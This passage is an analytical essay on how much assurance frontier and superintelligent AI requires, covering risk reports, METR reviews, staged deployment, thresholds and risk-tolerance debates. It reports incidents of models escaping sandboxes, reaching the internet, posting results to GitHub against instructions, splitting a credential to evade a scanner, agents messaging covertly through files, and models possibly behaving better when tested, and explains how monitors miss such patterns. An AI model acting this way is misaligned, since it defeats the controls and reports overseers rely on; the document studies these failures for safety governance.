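| Unnoticed misalignment in every setting leads towards a catastrophe | Mitigation is somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards in the last case, so the argument depends heavily on that case not arising. The company gives four reasons for thinking it very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training the current models received, and its alignment assessment of them. These reasons are not fully independent, because if models behave better when they recognise a test, the assessments of both the earlier and the current models could be wrong. Anthropic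 lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it thinks and that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is not a catastrophic risk, whatever its goals, so evaluators can reach this conclusion without knowing what those goals are.

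Jurkovic and colleagues gave the safeguards less credit partly because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version of its report. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which is a serious weakness. Suppose an assessment always reports low risk when the risk is low, but also does so 80% of the time when the risk is high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of high risk before reading it should still think there is about a 17% chance afterward.

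The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. When Anthropic reviewed their text, it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Independent checks of this kind are still uncommon. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an audit or outside testing of its main claim.

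### When capability no longer limits the risk

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's main disagreement was that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found the evidence inadequate. The argument drew on a small survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

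It is getting harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

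A superintelligent system can, by definition, do more than the people checking it, so they can no longer argue that "it could not do this if it tried." The case for its safety would rest on alignment tests and safeguards, which are the parts of Anthropic's argument that METR credited least. Better tests would help, but there is no agreed way to tell how good they are. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

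A developer can restrict what the system can affect, as the float switch does at the water plant, and so keep some of the protection that limited capability now provides. Engineers can test the switch as often as they like, and it works the same way whether or not they are watching.

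## Can staged deployment keep the risk within limits?

A developer who has neither a proof nor conclusive tests can still deploy a system in stages. This means increasing, in small steps, the system's capability, its access to other machines and its freedom to act alone. The developer takes each step only when the evidence from earlier steps supports it. At the water plant, an AI system might first run a simulated plant, then advise the staff, then set one small valve with a person's approval. It would control the pumps alone only after good results at every earlier step. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, treats safety as a science in which developers learn from "iterative deployment" as well as from theory.

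Staged deployment can offer at most a probabilistic guarantee, and only if someone shows that the risk at each stage is small and that the combined risk stays within the limit.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Developers need rules for when to take the next step and when to stop. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have committed to strengthen safeguards or halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only an undergraduate science degree.

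A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The safety case for letting a system set one valve at the water plant might rest on the valve's maximum flow, the size of the tank and tests of the float switch. None of that would justify letting the system write advice for the staff, so each new step in the deployment needs its own safety case.

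OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

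Thresholds are useful only if tests give enough warning. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed one group of tests to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought this posed minimal risk as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale.

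### What three developers have promised

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company plans to revise it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, an internal body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly.

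| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons; help with new kinds; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability | "Critical capability levels", plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| What the company promises | Published plans and risk reports, with protections for each threshold | Sufficient safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical | An approved safety case before broad deployment |
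| Who checks | The company, with outside reviews of some risk reports | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group and under a board committee | An internal governance body |

All three companies still judge their own systems. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the April update an improvement but calls its new governance section thin and objects to the limited outside accountability. Anthropic gives outsiders a larger role, and the trust that elects most of its board can request an external review.

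Anthropic weakened its promises in another way in February 2026. It had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to follow them only where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

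Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Even if GovAI is right, a developer cannot base a guarantee about its system on a threshold it will respect only when its competitors do.

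### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models more than once. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot".

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that threshold. *Path to Astra*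 explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

On 20 September, a different model that was being trained as an agent found a gap in the service that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to get out and send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

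OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the stages a model now goes through. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes them in detail.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
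| Public release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI reviews the safety of a model and its safeguards before its staff use the model, and again before release. Before staff use, it tests whether the model gets around security restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Before release, it examines the alerts that monitors raised during staff use, and outside testers evaluate the most capable models.

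The research stage depends on isolation because OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the decision to train without live internet access in October. Three barriers now separate a model from the internet: a restricted workspace, a virtual machine around it, and a boundary around the whole cluster of computers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through them. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

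Staff can also stop jobs through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the output also stops if the system goes down. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. Under the targets OpenAI announced in August, an alert could take 30 minutes and staff then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so the halt would have been about 1% of the total delay. If the 10,000 agents OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem each took one action a second, they would still take 350,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect. The halt therefore works best with barriers that limit what those actions can affect.

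### Finding errors while they are small

The best argument for staged deployment is that limited use can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, before they do much damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, was built to work alone for very long periods, and a small number of staff used it under monitoring.

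In one task, the model improved a method for training a small language model. It was instructed to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task's public documentation said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

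In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. The model wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each action could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checked actions one at a time would have missed the pattern.

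OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

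This is good evidence that stages can catch errors that earlier tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because several weeks of limited use is a short trial and OpenAI already knew about the replayed cases. OpenAI could not undo even the small leak to GitHub. It quickly withdrew the results, but other participants had seen them, and at least six later record-setting entries cite them.

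Staged deployment also lets a developer use each system to check its successor. OpenAI already has its strongest models test its isolation measures, and expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, the checker is less outmatched. But as in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, adding checkers helps only where the task favours the checker.

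The checkers also have to be honest. In the July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software service. Anthropic warns that AI systems may be able to manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment once they do much of the research behind it, so its policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. An earlier model's report on its successor would not meet that standard, although a machine-checked proof about a pump controller would.

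### Twenty small risks

Small risks accumulate over many stages, as they do when a world model may be wrong at each step. If each of twenty stages carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Few people would accept that risk, though each stage might look reasonable to the committee approving it. To keep the total at 1%, the risk at each stage would have to be about one in 2,000.

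| Risk at the first step | How the risk changes | Total risk over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays the same | 18% |
| 1% | Halves at every step | 2% |
| 1% | Grows by a fifth at every step | 87% |
| 0.05% | Stays the same | 1% |

Supporters of staged deployment expect the risk to fall with each step, because developers learn from what went wrong and fix it, while critics expect it to rise, because each system is more capable than the last. Both effects are real, and the total risk depends on which is stronger. In the table's worst case, the risk at the last step alone is 32%, and a developer who could measure the risk would stop long before reaching that step.

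A clean record is weak evidence about which row applies. After twenty steps without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk per step is about 14%, by the calculation behind the rule of three, and this assumes the risk is the same at each step. Developers therefore can't establish a figure like 1% by counting successful steps. They can count small but more common failures, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, but then they need to know how often a small failure would become a catastrophe.

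### The first system that can defeat its safeguards

Staged deployment is weakest if the risk jumps suddenly. A three-metre flood wall holds back every flood up to three metres, but that perfect record doesn't show what will happen in a flood of 3.1 metres. Similarly, every AI system too weak to get past its safeguards will stay within them, whatever its goals. The first system able to get past them might also recognise the earlier tests and behave well until it has enough access to succeed, so the developer would see good results right up to the failure.

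Engineers at the water plant know the height of the wall, so they can stop before the water reaches the top. AI developers try to find the equivalent limit by attacking their own safeguards. If skilled people and the strongest existing model cannot get past them, a slightly stronger model may not be able to either. This is a reasonable argument for small steps, but it depends on a margin between the safeguards' strength and the model's abilities that nobody can yet measure well, and training can increase those abilities more than the developer intended.

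A model can also cause harm before any review for release. The July escape happened in an internal evaluation, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. No OpenAI model had then met the Critical threshold, so the rule requiring safeguards during development at that level did not apply. OpenAI's new stages close part of this gap by isolating and monitoring models during training. But models used by staff still have access to the internet, internal messages and source code months before most customers could see a problem.

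Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which fits what happened in July. Axios reported opinions rather than measurements, but the employees who hold them have seen evidence that the public has not.

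Competition pressures companies to shorten or weaken every stage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and acknowledges that its stronger security brings great cost and delay. A rival that skipped these measures would save money and time. A company that expects rivals to catch up during a three-month trial has a reason to cut it to one month, and the shorter trial will usually find fewer problems.

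### Less time for each step

Progress in AI research is also shortening the stages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems' help with the research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

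Because METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, its estimate is the best available from outside the company. However, other outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

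Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if AI systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates progress. "Dramatically" means that the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate would then fit two such years into one, for a factor of $9 \times 9 = 81$.

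Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on expectations is sensible, because waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. In its May review, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic argument for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI systems fully automate it.

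Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, though the company says it may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its policy commits it to measures such as logging all critical development activity, ambitious security projects, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports. The policy also recommends that any developer that reaches the threshold make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

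Faster progress can make each step more dangerous if safety research does not speed up equally, and some evidence takes a fixed time to collect. If a new level of capability arrives every six months and a trial with staff takes four, developers have two months to fix any problems the trial finds. If progress doubles in speed, the next level arrives after three months, before the trial has finished.

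### Limits on the pace of progress

Both companies have therefore proposed ways to slow down together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. A lower loss means a better model. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

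Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which shared the company's own loss figures. Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A limit on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A developer could also change its loss figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test.

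oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives examples that use a general index of capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Under the same limit, the change from GPT-4o to o1 would have counted as no step. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast losses fall at different companies but not the losses themselves. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

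Someone has to verify any such limit, and METR's redacted assessment shows how difficult that is while companies keep their methods secret from one another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours both joint action by developers and government measures, and elsewhere OpenAI supports international rules on when development should slow or stop.

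A US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make some of this compulsory. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in December 2026 that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This goes further than a voluntary pause because competitors would also have to comply, but it would bind only companies within reach of American law. Some researchers want a prohibition, which would be much stricter.

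A speed limit gives developers time to examine each system, but it would reduce the risk at each step only if they used that time to find and fix problems. Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress continued at twice its earlier rate, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

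## How much assurance should be required before a superintelligent system is built?

People who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about whether to build a superintelligent system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today could sensibly accept a much higher risk. Better testing wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about how to weigh a catastrophe against the benefits and whose interests count.

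### What regulators require of aircraft and reactors

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. The first and third limits in this table come from official documents cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), and the second comes from *Affirmative safety* (2024).

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely (US) | One in a billion per flight-hour |
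| Damage to a reactor's core (US, for new designs) | One in 10,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the public because of a nuclear plant (UK) | "Unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year, "broadly acceptable" below one in a million |

These limits rest on operating experience. If 400 reactors each just met the American limit, one core would suffer damage about every 25 years, so regulators can compare the limit with the actual accident record. Aircraft engineers can't wait a billion hours for a failure, so they combine the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors. Nobody has ever run a superintelligent system, so there is no operating experience to use, and if one caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

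Estimates of the risk from AI depend mostly on judgement, and they vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. That doesn't show who is right, since people who already worry about a danger have more reason to read about it.

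Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds. They think that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

Many developers judge a system by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds compared with some baseline, instead of setting an absolute limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose inconsistent baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, ten models in a row could each add one percentage point of risk and look acceptable, even though together they add ten. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI governance never settled how safe a system must be, which let arms-race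 thinking lower the standard.

### Waiting until someone shows it is safe

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. By the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. A commenter on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development.

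Scher and colleagues at MIRI have proposed a treaty that shows what a prohibition might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

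The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs $10^{24}$ operations today would need about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ in ten years, far below the level inspectors would monitor.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. His prohibition would mainly target a runaway to superintelligence, while strong institutions would manage the powerful general systems that already exist. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes building the controls into AI chips. A chip could refuse to connect to chips not on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator keeps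 renewing its licence. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act before another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

The best argument for all these proposals is that anyone who wants to expose everyone to a risk should have to provide evidence that the risk is small. If that evidence doesn't exist, that is a reason not to build the system.

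The impossibility theorems don't rule out meeting the Statement's standard, because it requires consensus rather than a proof covering every possible program. For a system that can only set pumps and valves through a verified gatekeeper, engineers could probably agree on what to check. Agreement on an open-ended system would be much harder. Stuart Russell, who also thinks developers should have to prove safety, told Handelsblatt in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

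Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a track record of several years and agree on which methods work. But researchers would have to build that record on weaker systems, and success with those may not carry over to the first system able to defeat its safeguards. The Statement also doesn't define "broad" consensus, and one determined group of sceptics could block a consensus forever. Supporters of a conditional ban should specify which evidence would change their minds, or the ban may become permanent even though nobody decided to make it so.

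### Never building it

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban because he thinks people cannot control a superintelligent system. In his 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI*, he considers a system that receives the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it refuses, it has also failed to follow an order, so no system can follow every order. This is correct, but it gives little reason to expect a catastrophe, because operators can exclude such orders from those the system accepts.

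The theorems of Turing and Rice don't support a permanent ban either. They rule out a method that judges every program correctly, but Yampolskiy needs a claim about every possible superintelligent system, including those designed to be checked. His claim that nobody has shown control to be possible is better supported. However, that is a reason to wait, not to ban such systems permanently, because someone may still find a proof.

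A stronger argument for "never" is that the system would have to stay under control for as long as it ran. As with staged deployment, small risks add up unless they keep falling. A constant 0.1% yearly chance of losing control becomes 63% over 1,000 years, but if the yearly chance halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 2%. The argument depends on whether people can keep making the system safer, and no theorem shows whether they can.

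### Limits with a number

In an interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell suggests limiting the chance of extinction to between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, one in ten million per year, and proposes a stricter limit for extinction because it is much worse.

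Russell's figure for a meltdown is a thousand times stricter than the American limit for core damage, though core damage doesn't always release radiation. His resulting limit on extinction risk is also stricter than the British limits. British regulators find a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death broadly acceptable, which would mean about 8,000 expected deaths a year if it applied to everyone on Earth. Russell's limit would mean between 8 and 80. A stricter limit seems reasonable for an event that would also prevent all future generations from existing.

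Russell concludes that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. According to the interview, company leaders put the risk at 10% to 25%. Even at 10%, the risk would be ten million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Nobody can measure a risk as small as that limit by testing, so in practice his standard would permit only systems with a proof whose assumptions are almost certainly true.

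Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk from AI, but it also prolongs the period in which something else might destroy civilisation. If these other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, superintelligence would remove them, and safety research cuts the AI risk by 5% of its current value each year, then waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to about 2%, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%.

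If research cut the AI risk by only 1% of its value each year, the same reasoning would justify accepting a risk of about 9%. Slow safety research therefore makes a higher risk look acceptable, because waiting achieves less. This is logical if the only choice is when to launch, but it is a poor rule for a regulator, who can also demand better research.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's acceptable risks are higher still, because he considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligent system might cure most of what kills them. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

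In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability $x$, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below 97%. This is a break-even point and not a risk that Bostrom recommends. It also depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

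A delay can be worthwhile even below the break-even point, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. In the next model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r},$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 2.5%, which fits a life expectancy of 40 years if people are equally likely to die in any year. If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, the formula gives 19%. A system that starts with a 20% risk of killing everyone should then launch after about eight months.

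But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not near death. With that figure, the formula gives 6%, and the wait grows from eight months to more than 11 years. This is a rough correction, since death rates rise as people age, but it shows that the first few years of delay would cause far fewer deaths than the model implies. Bostrom's more elaborate models mostly keep the 2.5% rate but add features such as risk aversion and a better quality of life. In these models, the best wait is usually a few months or years.

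Considering future generations changes the answer much more. Bostrom sets them aside in this paper but notes his 2003 finding that even very long delays could be best for them if the delays reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

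Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive work into secret or military programmes, or let chips and algorithms improve in the meantime so that progress resumes with a dangerous leap.

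This advice is weak because it assumes the danger begins at deployment. OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation, before any deployment. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. A later pause gives researchers better evidence, but it works only if they can contain the system while they collect that evidence.

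### Who may accept the risk

Eight billion people cannot individually consent to a superintelligent system the way a patient consents to surgery. Their interests also conflict. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

A few companies now in effect decide for everyone how much assurance is enough. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm, but that investors would remove any who did so alone. Binder argues that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than is best for humanity. The people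 who would gain most from a launch are therefore poorly placed to judge what risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges. Russell, according to NDTV, wants governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence. This would be a great improvement, but a national regulator has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries. A treaty would do better, though the Executive Council in the one Scher and colleagues propose would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so most of the world would still have no vote on when to lift the treaty's ban.

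### The standard we apply to people

We let people drive cars and run power stations without a proof that they will behave. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that we should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. An agent meets his standard if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible.

Minai argues that useful agents need autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, and that these same abilities let them deceive and disobey. He thinks even a robot waiter would need them all, because otherwise it would make bad choices or keep asking for instructions. He concludes that perfect alignment is incompatible with general intelligence. This is plausible for an agent that has to cope with anything that happens, but a robot that only carries dishes from the kitchen to the tables needs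 few of these abilities, and many useful systems could be similarly limited.

The comparison with people fails in two ways for a superintelligent system. First, the system could act on a much larger scale. If its copies take ten million actions a day and 99.99% are acceptable, 1,000 a day will be unacceptable. Second, the copies may share the same flaw and fail together, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

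The system's power matters even more. We tolerate imperfect people because others can usually notice what they do, resist them and repair the damage. A dishonest accountant can ruin a firm, but still faces auditors and the police. A superintelligent system might outwit everyone who tried to restrain it, and a standard of "almost always acceptable" doesn't limit how bad the exceptions may be. Minai himself says that AGI could out-think people and increase its own abilities, and that its risks therefore differ in kind from those of nuclear weapons. His standard could still work for everyday behaviour, such as the tone of a letter to the water plant's staff, if a much stricter one covered the few actions that could cause a disaster.

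### A society that can survive mistakes

The assurance a system needs also depends on how well society could cope with its failure. If the town has a second reservoir and an overflow basin, it can accept a less reliable controller. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad range of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and think it should become central. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on making every model safe or keeping models out of the wrong hands.

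If a system has a 1% chance of failing badly, and society's defences could contain 99% of such failures, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000. A developer might find it very hard to achieve that hundredfold reduction by training the model. Better defences also help against criminals who use an aligned system, and they remain useful if forecasts of superintelligence prove wrong.

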